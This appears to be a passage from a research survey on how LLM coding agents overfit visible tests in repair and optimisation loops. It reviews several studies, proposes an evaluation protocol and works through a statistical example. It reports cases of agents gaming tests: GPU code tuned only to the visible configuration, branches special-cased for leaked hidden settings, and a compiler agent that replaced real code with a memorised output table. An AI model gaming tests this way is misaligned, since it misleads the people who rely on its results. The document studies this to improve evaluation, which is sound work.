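When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, because the competitors had barely overfitted. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also found little overfitting when agents based on Claude Opus tried to improve machine-learning models on eight datasets. The models' scores on hidden data stayed close to their scores on the data used for feedback. When the agents were told only whether each model beat the best so far, they did at least as well as when they saw full scores.

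This suggests that the conflict over feedback is sometimes mild, but there are two reasons to be cautious about applying the result to program synthesis. The agents received feedback based on at least 5,000 examples, whereas a repair loop may have 20 tests. The agents also had separate training data to learn from, while in a repair loop the failing test is often the only evidence of what the program got wrong.

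The agents could also overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of 102 saved results, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the hidden one. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce each result from a description of the method in at most 128 tokens, without the validation data. It failed in all 38 of these cases and in only 6 of the other 64. A similar check might work for programs, since a short description can't contain a table of memorized answers, but it would also flag a correct program with a long list of genuine special cases, such as tax rules.

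### How large the gap is in practice

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 31 Python tasks where a program had to work and resist attacks. The study ran five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, with five repetitions of each task. The hidden tests covered different behaviours from the visible ones, such as another way of encoding the same attack.

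| What the model received | Programs that passed the visible tests | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The task only, one attempt | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| The same, then raw test failures for up to two repairs | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| The task with all visible tests, one attempt | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |

The repair loop started from the same first attempts as the first row and changed only those that had failed. Repair therefore added 147 accepted programs, of which 37 (25 percent) failed the hidden tests. Repair was still worthwhile, because it raised the number of programs that passed both sets of tests from 201 to 311. As with Ahmed and colleagues' patches, harder tasks may explain the higher failure rate.

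A loop can also stop too early to benefit from feedback. In one configuration with DeepSeek, all 55 first attempts passed the visible tests, so the loop attempted no repairs, although about 18 percent of them failed the hidden tests.

Gallego ran loops in which Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. Of 53 programs that beat the original on the visible configurations, 16 (30 percent) brought no real gain on a hidden one. Two of the 16 could not gain speed because the hardware was already near its limit. Most of the others were tuned to the visible configurations. One program from Opus ran 8.14 times as fast as the original when a setting called d was 2, as in every visible test, but 10 percent slower when d was 3. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the tests, and the task descriptions required code that worked for any setting.

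The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests can be much larger for big programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, and longer searches didn't reliably close it.

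Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones narrowed the gap for a SQL database from 35 to 9 points but widened it by 25 points for a C compiler.

Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so even a program written without any tests might show a gap. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimized for the tests at the expense of the real goal. A second hidden set, made in the same way as the visible tests, would separate the two causes. Suppose a program passes 98 percent of the visible tests, 90 percent of hidden tests of the same kind and 60 percent of tests that combine features. About 8 points of the gap then come from fitting particular tests, and fresh tests of the same kind would fix only those. The other 30 come from behaviour that the visible tests never covered.

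### An evaluation protocol

The order of the steps matters, because each decision can leak into the next:

1. **Split the tests before the first run.** Divide them by type of behaviour, so that the hidden tests aren't near copies of the visible ones. Run both sets on a program known to be correct. Then check that the task description doesn't give the hidden tests away.
2. **Fix the round budget, the stopping rule and the prompts.** Choose them on separate tasks and report them, as Kiecker and colleagues recommend for round budgets.
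3. **Keep hidden results from the generator.** Run the hidden tests only after the loop has stopped.
4. **Run independent sampling at equal cost.** Use the same tasks, first attempts and visible tests, and spend the same amount on tokens and checking.
5. **Save every candidate.** Report each round's raw results beside the best result so far.
6. **Report counts with intervals.** Include the tasks on which the loop accepted nothing.

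*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) hides 30 to 60 percent of the tests. Leaks about the hidden tests are easy to overlook. Three task descriptions in Gallego's benchmark mentioned the hidden configuration, and four of the winning programs contained a special branch for it and passed the hidden check easily. Gallego then reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure. On one of them, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the hidden configuration with the disclosure and at 0.68 times without it.

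Step 3 applies to people as well. Someone who looks at the hidden results, changes the prompt and runs the loop again has turned the hidden tests into feedback. Faults that hidden tests expose still need fixing, so TDAD moves the test that exposed the fault to the visible set and builds the program again. The next measurement then needs new hidden tests.

Raw results matter because a best-so-far curve can't fall, even when a program gets worse. Agyekum and Santos found that the raw share of security checks passed dipped from 83.4 to 82.6 percent in the last round, which the best-so-far curve didn't show. The gap between the curve and the program's actual quality can be far larger when a loop selects by visible score. In one SpecBench run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table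 of memorized outputs, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table, so a chart of the best visible score would show progress even though the selected program's hidden score had fallen to zero.

Reporting the highest hidden score from any round would be just as wrong, because that uses the hidden tests to choose the program. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments with machine-learning agents in which choosing this way raised the share of competition medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Users wouldn't get that gain, because they have no hidden scores to choose by.

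### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a loop has five rounds for each of 200 tasks and accepts a program for 160 of them. After the loop has finished, 24 of the 160 fail the hidden tests:

| Round | Tasks attempted | Programs accepted | Of these, failed hidden tests | Total accepted so far | Total that passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 8 (8%) | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 100 | 32 | 6 (19%) | 132 | 118 |
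| 3 | 68 | 15 | 4 (27%) | 147 | 129 |
| 4 | 53 | 8 | 3 (38%) | 155 | 134 |
| 5 | 45 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 160 | 136 |

The observed false acceptance rate is 24 out of 160, or 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson) of about 10 to 21 percent. Both totals on the right rise in every round, but the raw counts show that the fifth round added two good programs and three bad ones.

The interval assumes 160 separate tasks. If the 160 programs came from 40 tasks with four runs each, and all four runs of a task ended the same way, there would be only 40 independent results. The interval would then run from about 7 to 29 percent. For this reason, Liang and colleagues treat the task as the unit of analysis. None of their comparisons between methods was statistically significant, despite 2,705 runs.

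The interval also doesn't cover mistakes in the hidden tests. If the tests catch only 80 percent of wrong programs, about 30 of the 160 programs are wrong, or 19 percent. If some tests reject correct programs, the true figure could be below 15 percent. With only 24 failures, someone can read them all to check for this.

Now suppose that independent sampling at equal cost gets 150 programs accepted, of which 12 fail the hidden tests. That leaves 138 good programs, compared with 136 for the loop. The same data could support all of these headlines:

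| Headline | Calculation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "The loop solves 80 percent of tasks" | 160 / 200 | Counts 24 programs that failed the hidden tests |
| "Repair raises success from 50 to 80 percent" | 100 / 200 and 160 / 200 | Also credits repair with what fresh attempts would have achieved |
| "The loop beats sampling by 5 points" | 160 / 200 against 150 / 200 | Disappears on the hidden tests |
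| "85 percent of accepted programs are correct" | 136 / 160 | Leaves out 40 unsolved tasks, and "correct" means only "passed the hidden tests" |
| "Only 12 percent of tasks end with a wrong program" | 24 / 200 | True of the failures found, but easy to mistake for the risk in an accepted program, which is 15 percent |
| "68 percent of tasks end with a program that passes the hidden tests" | 136 / 200 | None, if the hidden tests are sound |

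The first three are the most misleading, because they treat passing the visible tests as success. The 85 percent figure helps someone decide whether to trust an accepted program, but it is a poor way to rank loops, because a loop that accepted programs for only 20 tasks and got 19 right would score 95 percent.

A report should compare the loop with independent sampling task by task. If 14 tasks were solved only by the loop and 16 only by sampling, the difference is too small to justify preferring either method. A fair summary would be: "Within five rounds, the loop accepted programs for 160 of 200 tasks. Of these programs, 136 passed the hidden tests (68 percent of all tasks, 95 percent interval 61 to 74). Independent sampling at equal cost produced passing programs for 138 tasks."
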